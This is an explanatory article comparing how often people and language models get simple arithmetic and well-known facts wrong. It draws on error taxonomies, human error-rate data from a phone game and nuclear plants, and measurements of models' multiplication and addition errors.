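# Error rates of people and language models on simple arithmetic and well-known facts

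## Kinds of error, and what they might show

People and language models both make mistakes on questions whose answer or method nearly every educated adult has learned. In January 1998 Stephen Byers, then Britain's schools standards minister, called for children to learn their times tables by heart. When a radio presenter asked him for eight times seven, he said 54 instead of 56 (Prince, *7X8*, 1998). *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reported that GPT-5.2, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2025, answered 10,314 to 127 × 82, which is 10,414. What do these errors show about what Byers and GPT-5.2 know?

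A wrong answer might come from never having known the right one, from believing a false one, or from knowing the right one and failing to produce it. A listener who hears a single wrong answer on the radio can't tell which of these happened. Both Byers and GPT-5.2 may have known the right answer. Byers had presumably learned the eight times table at school, and GPT-5.2, as Sato points out, can write code to simulate fluid flow, which is much harder than multiplying 127 by 82.

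### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. Norman, a psychologist, worked from about 1,000 recorded incidents. Most are domestic, such as pouring orange juice into a coffee cup, but a few involve numbers and facts. One person who had recently played cards counted pages at a copying machine as "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King." Another recommended Lick Observatory for seeing the stars while picturing Palomar, and then wondered why. A third told a colleague about a degree from Harvard and a first job at Penn, but the degree was from Penn and the job was at Harvard.

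All of these people had the knowledge they needed. In Norman's account, an intention activates a set of *schemas*, stored routines for the parts of an action. Each schema fires when it is active enough and the situation approximately fits its conditions, so a familiar or recently used routine can take over from the intended one. Counting to ten is the start of more than one sequence, and the card game had left the wrong one active. Norman's 1983 follow-up, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, defines a slip more precisely as a case where the intention was proper but the result did not conform to it.

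Norman's 1981 paper did not count errors in choosing goals, making decisions or solving problems as slips. In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason classed them as mistakes. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces his definitions. Slips and lapses are failures in "the execution and/or storage of an action sequence", whether or not the plan was good. Mistakes are failures of judgement or inference in choosing an aim or the means to it, whether or not the actions then go to plan. A person can therefore make both kinds of error at once, by carrying out a bad method badly. According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, Reason also distinguished slips, which are observable actions that go wrong through failures of attention, from lapses, which are more internal and involve memory.

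Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 but writes 54 has made a slip. Someone who carries a 5 in a long multiplication and forgets it by the next column has had a lapse. A pupil who adds fractions by adding the numerators and then the denominators, so that 1/2 + 1/3 comes to 2/5, has made a mistake, because the method is wrong even though each addition is correct. Among factual errors, the remark about Lick Observatory is a slip. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008) describes a familiar lapse, in which someone starts to introduce a person whose name they know well and their mind goes blank. Someone who names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and believes it, has made a mistake.

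Ignorance is harder to classify. Reason describes one doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust a drug dose for a patient with kidney trouble, and a junior doctor who does not know that the dose needs adjusting. Reason classes both as mistakes, the first "rule-based" and the second "knowledge-based". For elementary questions, it helps to distinguish a false belief from a gap in knowledge, because a person who is aware of a gap can decline to answer, while a person with a false belief sees no reason to.

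Psychologists distinguish a slip from a mistake by whether the person corrects the error on seeing it and whether it comes back. People can correct a slip because they still have the right intention to compare the result with. After a mistake, the result matches the intention, so they notice nothing wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's observation that mistakes can pass unnoticed for long periods and remain a matter of debate even after someone detects them. A person who slips on 7 × 8 will usually get it right a minute later, whereas someone with a false belief about the answer will get it wrong the same way each time. *The effect of a Schema-based method on correcting persistent errors* describes students who repeatedly made the same errors on regular tests of basic arithmetic.

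Both signs can mislead. A failure to self-correct, for example, does not prove a false belief. Norman tells of a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror, said "window", and kept repeating it through several rounds of confusion. The driver was apparently checking whether the word had come out clearly, not whether it was the right word.

Slips also recur in the sense that, as Reason insists, errors take predictable forms and are not random. The answer 54 is an example. Adults mostly retrieve small products from memory instead of working them out, and when they retrieve the wrong number, it is usually another product. Campbell and Clark (1989) cite an earlier finding that 89% of adults' errors in simple multiplication are correct answers to some other problem in the table, as 54 is to 6 × 9. In *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic*, by Domahs, Domahs and colleagues (2007),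 24 students judged whether sums such as 8 × 4 = 36 were true. They found a wrong answer harder to reject when it shared its tens digit with the right one, as 54 does with 56. Prince printed four other public figures' replies to the same question, and two of them also said 54.

A slip is a *random error* in the sense that matters for measurement, because it comes and goes unpredictably when someone asks the same system the same question repeatedly. A *systematic error* recurs whenever the question, or the same kind of question, comes up. One of Prince's two, the writer Alan Bleasdale, insisted that he was very proud of knowing the tables and added, "I could have got anything but that one." His remark fits a slip and a single lasting gap in otherwise sound knowledge of the tables equally well, and only asking him the question again could show which it was.

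Some researchers distrust the language of human error because it blames the person. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) traces part of the objection to the Second World War, when the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied why B-17 bomber pilots kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. The two switches were identical and next to each other. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one and a wedge to the other, and the errors virtually disappeared, though the pilots knew no more than before. An *error rate*, the share of attempts that are wrong, therefore means little without details of the time, effort and tools involved. Such rates cannot be calculated from Norman's incidents because observers are selective in what they write down, which is why Norman withheld percentages.

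### Competence and performance

Linguists draw a related distinction between *competence*, the underlying knowledge of a language, and *performance*, the actual use of it. Chomsky (1965) took as the subject of linguistic theory an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by memory limits, distractions and "errors (random or characteristic)". Even a characteristic error, one that keeps coming back, can therefore belong to performance. Outside linguistics, competence is now commonly used more loosely to mean whatever a system is able to do, as opposed to what it does on a given occasion. Applied to arithmetic, the idea is that anyone who has the rule for long multiplication can in principle multiply numbers of any length, limited only by tiredness, paper and lifespan. *How many multiplications can we do?* disputes this, arguing that whatever such abilities we have are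 not infinite in any plausible sense. If so, there is some size of problem beyond which a wrong answer can't be explained as a slip by someone who could have got it right.

### How a language model produces an answer

Psychologists and linguists made these terms for people, and applying them to a language model requires some understanding of how the model produces an answer. The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are often pieces of words or groups of digits. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In Sato's example of 28 × 43, which assumes one digit per token, the output is 1, then 2, then 0, then 4, which makes 1204. The same number could also be produced with different tokens, such as "20"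 as a single token or a comma after the 1.

If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, the usual formula for its probability is

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the *temperature*, is a setting that the user or developer chooses. A high temperature evens the probabilities out and a low one sharpens them. Software that always takes the likeliest token is using *greedy decoding*. Software that draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, is *sampling*.

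The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can change the kind of error that appears. Suppose a model working on 127 × 82 has already written "10", gives the next digit a 55% probability of being 3 and a 45% probability of being 4, and always ends with 14 (these figures are invented). Under greedy decoding it answers 10,314 every time, which is a systematic error. Under sampling it answers 10,314 in 55% of attempts and the correct 10,414 in the rest, which is a random error. The model's computation up to that digit is the same in both cases. Sato used greedy decoding, so the wrong answer alone doesn't show how probable the right one was.

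Sato also instructed the model to answer with only the integer, so it had to produce the first digit before writing any working. In a *reasoning mode*, the model writes intermediate steps first: 127 × 80 = 10,160, then 127 × 2 = 254, then the sum. Each step becomes part of the text that later tokens depend on. A correct step therefore helps, but Sato notes that an early error often makes what follows wrong.

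A model can also call a tool. It writes out an expression, a calculator or code evaluates it, and the result returns as more text. Sato grants that a system with a calculator may have no upper limit on the multiplications it gets right. The model can still make errors, because it may skip the call when the numbers are small or mishandle the result. GPT-5.2's error rate on multiplication therefore depends on the combination of prompt, decoding rule, mode and tools.

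Psychologists distinguish slips from mistakes by intention. When a model gets a product wrong, nobody can tell its intention, if it has one, from a five-digit answer. It is easier to check whether the error recurs.

### Two systems with the same error rate

Suppose two systems take a test of 100 elementary questions. System A has an independent 5% chance of getting each question wrong on each attempt. System B always fails the same five questions and always answers the other 95 correctly. Both have an error rate of 5%, and taking the test once will hardly distinguish them, because B misses five questions and A misses about five, give or take two.

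Giving the test a second time distinguishes A from B. B misses the same five questions again, while A misses about five that are mostly different, because the chance that it misses a given question both times is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. If A missed five questions the first time, the chance that it misses all five again is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million.

Repetition also corrects most of A's errors. If the examiner asks each question three times and takes the majority answer, A fails only when at least two of the three attempts are wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. With five attempts, it falls to about 0.1%.

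| Questions wrong, out of 100 | System A (average) | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One sitting | 5 | 5 |
| Both of two sittings | 0.25 | 5 |
| Majority of three attempts | 0.7 | 5 |
| Majority of five attempts | 0.1 | 5 |

Voting does not correct B's errors, because B gives the same answer to a question every time. Correcting them requires teaching B the five answers or giving it a tool that supplies them.

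Most real systems lie somewhere between A and B, with a chance of error that varies from question to question. Voting favors the more common answer, so it can make errors more likely on questions that a system usually gets wrong. For example, the hypothetical model that writes 10,314 in 55% of samples is wrong 57% of the time after a vote of three and 59% after a vote of five.

A's errors correspond only loosely to slips, and B's to mistakes. B may hold five false beliefs or have five gaps in its knowledge. It may also be a model that uses greedy decoding and ranks the right answer a close second on the same five questions every time. Repeating a question shows whether an error is stable, but not why it is.

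People have drawn two broader conclusions from wrong answers to easy questions. The first is that a system that gets such a question wrong does not know the answer. Critics draw this conclusion more readily about language models than about ministers, and some defenders reply that human errors undercut it. The second is that a fallible thinker may not be certain even that 2 + 2 = 4, because anyone who has ever got a simple sum wrong could be making a mistake now.

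## How often people get simple arithmetic wrong

Byers's error on 7 × 8 is common. *Arithmetic on Your Phone* (Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues, 2016) studied mental arithmetic through a phone game whose players got products of that size wrong about 13% of the time. People who write formulas and program code at their own pace get 1% to 5% of them wrong, and trained staff doing routine tasks in nuclear power plants get about 0.1% wrong. These rates differ partly because the tasks differ and partly because people could give some tasks more time and care than others.

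### A phone game with 90,000 problems

The game, an Android app called Moravec, trains people to square four-digit numbers in their heads. Players start with easy problems such as 5 + 9 and 9 × 4 and work through 150 levels of 20 problems each. In the two weeks after its release, 513 people solved more than 90,000 problems of all kinds, which Zimmerman and colleagues estimate is ten times the scale of earlier experiments. Among the 448 players who filled in a form about themselves, the average age was 26, 82% had finished high school and 28% had a university degree. Most players were Argentinian. They were unpaid and heard of the game through a few Facebook posts, so they probably liked arithmetic more than most people do.

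Players made more errors as the numbers got larger. The researchers measured size by the product of the two operands, even for addition, and fitted straight lines to the error rates. When the operands differ, the lines are:

- addition: error rate = 1.6% + 0.071% × product of the operands
- multiplication: error rate = 1.56% + 0.211% × product of the operands

The fitted error rate for 7 + 8 is 1.6% + 0.071% × 56, or 5.6%, where 56 is the product of the operands. For 7 × 8 it is 1.56% + 0.211% × 56, or 13.4%. People find problems with equal operands easier, so these have separate formulas, 1.2% + 0.051% × product for addition and 2.83% + 0.06% × product for multiplication. As a result, 8 × 8 has half the fitted error rate of 7 × 8, although its answer is larger.

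| Operands | Fitted error rate, addition | Fitted error rate, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 4 and 7 | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| 7 and 8 | 5.6% | 13.4% |
| 8 and 8 | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| 8 and 9 | 6.7% | 16.8% |

The fitted lines also give a rough estimate of how players would do on a test of the whole times table. There are 64 products of factors from 2 to 9, counting 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 separately. Adding the fitted error rates gives 4.36 expected errors on the 56 products with unequal factors and 0.40 on the eight squares. A player who answered all 64 once would make about 4.8 errors on average, an error rate of 7.4%. The same calculation for the 64 sums gives 2.3 errors, or 3.6%. These totals are calculated from the fits rather than observed.

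A straight line also hides differences between problems of similar size. Players were about 0.3 seconds faster and made fewer errors on multiplications by 5 than the size of those problems would suggest. The line therefore overstates the error rate for a product like 5 × 9, and probably understates it for some products without a 5.

The fitted rates are averages over players, so they don't distinguish occasional slips from products that some players never learned. Each player might miss 7 × 8 on about two attempts in fifteen, like the imaginary System A, or two players in fifteen might never have learned it properly and miss it every time, like System B. The truth is probably a mixture, since the players included children as young as 12 and university graduates. If a few weak players made many of the errors, a typical player would make fewer than 4.8 errors on the full table.

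The game's rules encouraged speed. To pass a level, a player needed 15 correct answers, and answers that came too slowly did not count. A player could therefore get a quarter of the problems wrong and still move up. Players had time to recall an answer but little reason to check it. The fitted response time for 7 × 8 was about 4.4 seconds, including typing the answer and pressing enter.

Some of the errors must have been typing errors. In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), Raymond Panko, a University of Hawaii researcher who has compiled error rates from many fields, put people's accuracy in mechanical actions such as typing at 99.5% to 99.8%. At that accuracy, typing two digits and pressing enter would produce an error in roughly 1% of answers. That is not far below the 1.6% at which both lines start, so typing could account for much of the error rate on the easiest problems, but only a small part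 of the 13.4% on 7 × 8.

### Why the wrong answers are usually other products

In multiplication, 43% of players' errors were neighbors in the times table, meaning answers that would be right if one of the factors were larger or smaller by one. For 6 × 8 = 48, the neighbors are 40, 42, 54 and 56. Zimmerman and colleagues found that players gave these neighbors much more often than the four numbers closest to the right answer, which for 48 are 46, 47, 49 and 50. If players had been guessing, or counting up and losing track, their wrong answers would have tended to fall close to the right one.

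The 89% that Campbell and Clark cite is higher because it includes every product in the table, not just the nearest four. Byers's answer counts toward the 89% but would not count toward the 43%, because 54 is 6 × 9 and both factors are off by one. Kraut and Pixner (2022) report in *Language does arithmetic* that most of adults' multiplication errors fall in a broader category, *operand errors*, which are wrong answers from the times table of one of the two factors, such as 24 for 3 × 6. Byers's answer is not an operand error either, because 54 is in neither the seven nor the eight times table.

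The *interacting-neighbors model*, which Verguts and Fias published in 2005, offers an explanation for these patterns. It treats memory for the times table as a network in which related products help or hinder one another. For 7 × 4, it works roughly like this:

1. The problem activates the stored answer, 28. It also activates, more weakly, the answers to the neighboring problems: 21 (7 × 3), 35 (7 × 5), 24 (6 × 4) and 32 (8 × 4).
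2. Each of these answers activates its tens digit and its units digit separately. The answer 28 supports a 2 in the tens place and an 8 in the units place.
3. Different digits in the same place compete, while answers that share a digit reinforce it. In the tens place, 21 and 24 add to the support for 2, and 35 and 32 support 3. In the units place, 8 has no help from the neighbors, but each of its rivals (1, 5, 4 and 2) has only one weak supporter.
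4. The digits with the most support become the answer. If a neighbor happens to be unusually active, one or both of its digits can win instead.

By the same reasoning, 7 × 8 should be hard. Its neighbors are 48, 49, 63 and 64. None of them has a 5 in the tens place or a 6 in the units place, so none supports the right answer. Two support a 4 in the tens place and two support a 6. The model could also explain why someone might answer 54. Among the products of factors from 2 to 9, only 54 and 56 are in the fifties, so a person who retrieves the right tens digit but the wrong product can only answer 54.

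A shared digit therefore helps people produce the right answer, but Domahs and colleagues found that it also makes a wrong answer with the same digit harder to reject.

Comparisons between languages somewhat support the idea that people handle the two digits separately. German speakers say the units first, so 23 is "three-and-twenty", while English and Italian speakers say the tens first. In an earlier study of adults, a shared tens digit influenced English speakers more than German speakers. Kraut and Pixner set out to repeat that study with children, and gave 46 third-graders in Austria and northern Italy a choice between two answers to each problem. When the wrong answer shared its tens digit with the right one, Italian speakers were affected more than German speakers by whether the wrong answer was also a product from the same table. Kraut and Pixner concluded that German-speaking children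 pay less attention to the tens digit. Their evidence is modest, since the two groups had only 22 and 24 children.

The way people memorize multiplication tables also affects how well they recall them. Chinese schoolchildren learn each product with the smaller factor first, almost as a poem, and Zimmerman and colleagues cite a study in which Chinese speakers were faster and more accurate when problems came in that order. Their own Spanish-speaking players were generally faster with the larger factor first. One exception was 6 × 8, which rhymes in Spanish ("seis por ocho, cuarenta y ocho"), while 8 × 6 does not. Three other products rhyme in Spanish, and players answered all four faster in the rhyming order, although the evidence was weak for one of them. In all four, the second factor is also the last digit of the answer, and the researchers could not rule out that this explains the difference.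 Still, the results fit the view that people partly store multiplication facts as phrases.

This suggests that many wrong answers come from people who have learned the table but retrieved the wrong entry. Someone who had never learned it would have no reason to say 54 or 63 more often than 55 or 62. According to research that Kraut and Pixner cite, children's errors are already similar to adults' in second grade and follow the same pattern by fifth grade. But the pattern does not prove that any particular error is a slip, because someone who has firmly memorized 7 × 8 = 54 would also give a number from the table.

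### Error rates in slower work

In most practical work, people have more than four seconds and can check what they have written. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reported that people make errors in 1% to 5% of "simple but nontrivial" mental actions, such as calculating, writing, or composing a line of program code, with similar rates in experiments and in real organizations. The phone game's average error rate for addition, 3.6%, is within this range, as are the fitted rates for products of unequal factors up to 16. Error rates for the harder half of the times table are above it.

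Panko's range is very broad, however, and most of the data behind it do not concern arithmetic. The best-documented figures are for programming and spreadsheets:

| Work | Share with an error | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of program code | 1.9% | More than 6,000 code inspections in industry |
| Lines of program code | 2.0% | A national software quality study |
| Lines of program code | 3.2% | 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems |
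| Lines of program code | 3.7% | 2.5 million lines at AT&T |
| Spreadsheet cells | 3.9% | 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone |
| Spreadsheet cells | 1.2% to 2.5% | Three spreadsheets already in use |

The spreadsheet figure measures people's errors in deciding what to calculate and in entering it, since the computer does the arithmetic. In one experiment that Panko describes, 45% of the errors were errors of logic, such as a wrong formula, 31% were omissions, and 23% were mechanical errors, such as typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell. In the terms used for human error generally, errors of logic are mostly mistakes, omissions are often lapses, and mechanical errors are slips.

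The proportions depend heavily on the task. In a second experiment, participants had to calculate the cost of building two walls, each requiring a crew of two to work three eight-hour days. Many participants left out one of these numbers, for example by forgetting to multiply by the two people in a crew. Omissions made up 53% of the errors, and mechanical errors only 3%. Panko attributes the omissions to overloaded memory.

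If mechanical errors made up 3% to 23% of the errors in all 14 studies, people would have made such slips in roughly 0.1% to 0.9% of the cells they filled in. That is close to the 0.2% to 0.5% that Panko gives for mechanical actions in general. The rest of the 3.9% comes from mistakes in thinking about the problem. Comparing the 3.9% with a language model's error rate on multiplication would therefore be misleading, because the model is told exactly what to calculate.

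Another figure attributed to Panko's compilation, an error rate of about 1.5% for five-digit multiplication, circulates online without a unit, and the unit makes a large difference. Suppose the figure refers to multiplying two five-digit numbers by hand, and that errors are independent. If 1.5% is the rate per problem, people get 1.5% of problems wrong. If it is the rate per digit of a ten-digit answer, they get about 14% wrong (1 − 0.985¹⁰). If it is the rate for each of the 25 single-digit products, they get at least 31% wrong, before any errors in adding up.

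If the 1.5% error rate applied to the whole problem, the rate for each single-digit product would be below 0.06%, which is lower than Panko's error rate for pressing a key. People could achieve that only by catching nearly all their errors as they went. A rate per digit or per step seems more plausible, but the figure can't be used as a human baseline for long multiplication until someone establishes what unit it refers to.

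### Error rates in nuclear power plants

Much lower error rates are possible. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collects data on human error to estimate the risk of accidents. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, compiles results from power plants, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments. The draft describes the data as of June 2020, and the NRC released the database in January 2025.

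Under good conditions, the lowest error rates for noticing a signal or carrying out an action are between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Some of the evidence comes from maintenance records at German nuclear plants, where researchers counted both the errors and the number of times that staff had done the task:

| Error | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting to operate a valve during a sequence of steps | 1 in 1,470 | 0.07% |
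| Choosing the wrong control on a panel of similar ones | 7 in 8,058 | 0.09% |
| Misremembering professional knowledge in a frequent procedure | 2 in 2,088 | 0.10% |
| Skipping a step in a frequent sequence of tasks | 3 in 3,067 | 0.10% |

These rates are for well-trained staff who did the tasks often and had enough time to check their own actions. The third row is perhaps the closest to recalling a product from the times table, since it covers people retrieving something they know well. Its rate of 0.1% is less than a hundredth of the phone game's fitted rate for 7 × 8.

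The true rates may be higher, though. The researchers took the errors from a database of events that plants had to report. Xing and colleagues point out that if someone chose the wrong control and corrected it at once, the error might never have reached the database. They also note that nobody knows how often a colleague was checking the work. Players of the phone game had no colleague to catch an error before it counted. The rates are also imprecise, because each row has only one to seven errors.

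People can misread numbers much more often than these rates suggest. In one experiment in the NRC's collection, experienced pilots read aircraft dials while spinning in a centrifuge. They misread 7% of the dials at twice the force of gravity in the brightest light, and 63% at four times the force of gravity in the dimmest light.

### What raises and lowers the rate

People make more errors when they are asked to work faster, as Panko notes from research on language, and when they have more to keep in mind. Xing and colleagues cite data on dispensing medicines in which the error rate reached 50% when people had too little time and a bias toward the wrong conclusion. This is an extreme case, and it does not show how much of the phone game's error rate came from hurry. Measuring that would require giving the same people the same products with and without a time limit.

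Panko reports that experience reduces errors less than most people expect. Beginners typically make about twice as many errors as experienced workers, and error rates fall little after about six months on a job. In the German plant data, staff made errors in about 1 in 10,000 frequent, simple tasks, but in as many as 1 in 3 tasks that they performed extremely rarely. This effect seems far larger, but the two findings are compatible because someone can have years of experience in a job and almost none of a particular task. Many adults, for example, learned long multiplication at school and have hardly used it since.

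Panko reproduces multipliers for the effect of stress on error rates from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the nuclear industry. Moderately high stress doubles an experienced worker's error rate on a task with set steps, and multiplies it by five on a task that requires diagnosing a problem or keeping track of several things at once. For beginners, the multipliers are four and ten. Very low stress also doubles the error rate, presumably because people stop paying attention. If an experienced bookkeeper normally got 2% of calculations wrong, these multipliers would imply 4% under moderately high stress. They are best taken as rough guides, since Xing and colleagues warn that many older methods for estimating human error had little data behind them.

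Another experiment in the NRC's collection tested how interruptions affected people carrying out a series of steps on a computer. Without interruptions, they lost their place in 2% of cases. The rate rose to 4% after a 3-second interruption, 10% after 13 seconds and 14% after 22 seconds. Interruptions did not affect how well people carried out a step once they had chosen it, and they got 2% of steps wrong throughout. In written arithmetic, a person has to remember which column comes next and what to carry, so a short interruption could double the errors in keeping track without affecting single calculations such as 7 × 8.

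**Divided attention.** A second task can similarly raise error rates. Slides from the NRC describe an experiment in which airplane pilots had to notice signs of ice. They missed 2.8% when that was their only task, and 21% when they also had to respond to air traffic control.

**Fatigue.** Xing and colleagues report that fatigue has little effect on simple tasks but increases errors on complex ones. If this holds for arithmetic, a tired person would do almost as well as usual on single products and noticeably worse on long calculations. In most of the studies they reviewed, the effects of different conditions added up, so the extra errors of someone both tired and distracted would be about the sum of those caused by each condition alone. The main exception is when two tasks compete for the same memory. Someone already holding as many numbers in mind as possible may do far worse when a second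 task requires remembering anything else.

The evidence on incentives is less direct. Xing and colleagues cite an analysis of 55 reports, which found that ability and motivation had mostly independent effects on performance, so motivation helped people of high and low ability by similar amounts. But the analysis measured performance in general, not errors in arithmetic. Panko argues that most errors are blameless and come from the way memory and thought work, not from sloppiness. In his view, removing the conditions that cause extra errors lowers the rate, but some errors remain however hard people try.

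## How often language models get simple arithmetic wrong

Language models' error rates on simple arithmetic range from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on the model, the size of the numbers and what the model is allowed to do before it answers. GPT-5.2 got every product in the ordinary times table right without writing out any steps. Few players of the phone game would have got them all right. Some small models get most two-digit products wrong. In the largest study of counting, no model could reliably count more than 627 identical letters in a row.

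### The zero-error horizon

Sato measured how large a problem has to be before a model gets one wrong. For a fixed model, task and prompt, let T(*n*) be the set of all problems of size *n* or smaller, and let C be the set of problems that the model answers correctly. The *zero-error horizon* is

ZEH = max { *n* : T(*n*) ⊆ C },

which is the largest size up to which the model makes no errors at all. In multiplication, the size of a problem is its larger factor. A horizon of 126 therefore means that the model got all 126 × 126 = 15,876 products right, counting 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 separately, and then got at least one product wrong whose larger factor is 127.

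GPT-5.2 has this horizon when the prompt asks for the integer alone, and 127 × 82 is where it fails. Its horizons on two other tasks are much shorter:

| Task | Horizon | Problems within the horizon | Example of a failure just beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two whole numbers | 126 | 15,876 | 127 × 82 |
| Decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s | 4 characters | 30 | 11000 |
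| Decide whether a string of parentheses is balanced | 10 characters | 2,046 | A string of 11, which cannot balance because 11 is odd |

GPT-5.2 answered that the string 11000 contains an odd number of 1s, but it contains two. Anyone who can count to five can solve this problem, whereas few people can multiply 126 by 119 in their heads. The order of difficulty is therefore quite different for GPT-5.2 than for people.

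A single mistake can determine a model's horizon, while it barely affects the error rate. There are 253 products whose larger factor is 127, and one error among them is enough to limit GPT-5.2's horizon to 126. Sato regards this sensitivity as useful for safety, because an average can hide a rare failure on a small problem. It also makes the measure unstable. If a model with a horizon of 100 were changed slightly and then got one product whose larger factor is 10 wrong, its horizon would fall to 9, but its error rate would hardly change.

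The horizon also depends on the wording of the prompt. Sato tried five prompts on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family of models. The largest model's horizon ranged only from 40 to 45, but a middle-sized model's ranged from 26 to 43. A model's answer for a product inside its horizon is therefore fairly reliable with the tested prompt and somewhat less reliable with others.

Sato's definition assumes greedy decoding, which may not have been possible with GPT-5.2. Dai and Fan (2026) report in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* that OpenAI's GPT-5 models do not let users set the temperature. If so, each of the 15,876 right answers may have been a single random draw, and a second run could produce an error below 127. The error rate would still have to be very low, because a model with a 0.02% chance of error on each product would have only about a 4% chance of getting all 15,876 right.

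Some of these failures persisted with reasoning. In January 2026, Sato gave the parentheses problem to GPT-5.2's reasoning mode through its web interface, and the model often answered incorrectly.

### From memorized products to a method

Adults recall small products from memory but need a method to work out larger ones. Sato argues that Qwen2.5 models make a similar change from memory to a method as their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, increases. He tested models of seven sizes on all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99.

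| Parameters (billions) | Zero-error horizon | Errors in 9,801 products | Error rate | Errors that were off by 10, 20, … or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4,412 | 45% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 20 | 2,360 | 24% | 78% |
| 3 | 15 | 2,032 | 21% | 76% |
| 7 | 22 | 668 | 6.8% | 84% |
| 14 | 26 | 287 | 2.9% | 87% |
| 32 | 33 | 140 | 1.4% | 86% |
| 72 | 42 | 141 | 1.4% | 90% |

The smallest model's horizon ended when it answered 2 to 1 × 1, perhaps because it was adding. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's horizon ended when it answered 42 to 1 × 21, which is the answer to 2 × 21. The 32-billion-parameter model's horizon ended at 34 × 29. It answered 1,006 instead of 986, an error of exactly 20, as if it had mishandled a carry in long multiplication.

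If a model relies on memorized products, it should do better on those that appear often in its training text. Sato counted how often each product appears in C4, a large collection of web pages. The correlation between these counts and the models' results was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest. But carrying reduced the larger models' chances of a right answer more than the smaller models', relative to how each did on other products. That makes sense if the larger models are working the product out, since carrying makes a calculation harder but does not make a memorized answer harder to recall.

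This also helps explain why models with similar error rates can have different horizons. Gaps in memory can occur anywhere, including among small numbers, so even a few can keep the horizon low. Errors in carrying out a method should occur mostly with larger numbers. The two largest models made almost the same number of errors, but the 72-billion-parameter model got nine sizes further before its first error.

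The evidence for a change of method is only suggestive. Even in the smallest model, a correlation of 0.27 leaves most of the errors unexplained. The last digit of a product also depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model could learn to get it right without learning long multiplication. If that model also roughly estimated the product's size, many of its errors would be multiples of ten.

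Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found a similar combination in small models in *Close enough?*. They asked five open models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters, for 16,991 products, with no instruction beyond the problem. The set included every pair of one-digit and two-digit numbers. Overall accuracy ranged from 25% for Llama-3.2-3B to 61% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Qwen3.5-2B got 67% of products right when neither factor had more than two digits, but only 27% when both had three.

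Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one in 93% of cases, compared with about 44% expected by chance. For 99 × 55 = 5,445, it would be much more likely to answer 5,465 than 5,455. The effect was weaker in the two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma.

People's wrong answers are usually other entries from the times table, while Qwen3.5-2B's are close to the right size but have a wrong digit. But carrying made products harder for the model, as it does for people using long multiplication. Accuracy was highest on products with no carries, such as 40 × 22, and lowest on those with carries in more than two columns, such as 99 × 55.

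### Adding long numbers

Addition needs far fewer steps than multiplication, but models still make errors when the numbers are long. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) generated 100 random sums of two equally long numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits. They gave each model all 10,000 sums in the form "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025.

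Without code, every model's accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones. The grading was generous, since a reply counted as right if the correct sum appeared anywhere in it, even if the model then gave a different answer.

A person adding 20-digit numbers by hand would also make mistakes. Panko gives an error rate of 0.2% to 0.5% for mechanical actions. At that rate, just writing down 20 digits would introduce an error into 4% to 10% of sums, unless the person caught it.

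Most of the models' errors were of two kinds. In a *misalignment error*, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For example, 555 + 123 is 678, but if the 555 shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,550 + 123 = 5,673. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, a match that would almost never happen by chance.

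A *close carry error* is a mistake in carrying when a column adds up to 9, just too small to carry, or 10, just large enough. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, and a model that fails to carry gets 20 instead of 30. In 10 + 19, the units add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway gets 39 instead of 29. Models made these errors much more often than other carrying errors.

The order in which a model writes digits probably contributes to its arithmetic errors. A person adding on paper starts from the right and knows each carry before writing the next digit. A model that writes only the answer starts from the left, so it has to determine each carry before writing the digits to its right.

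Close carry errors and misaligned numbers together made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These percentages are shares of each model's errors, so they don't show which model was least accurate. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

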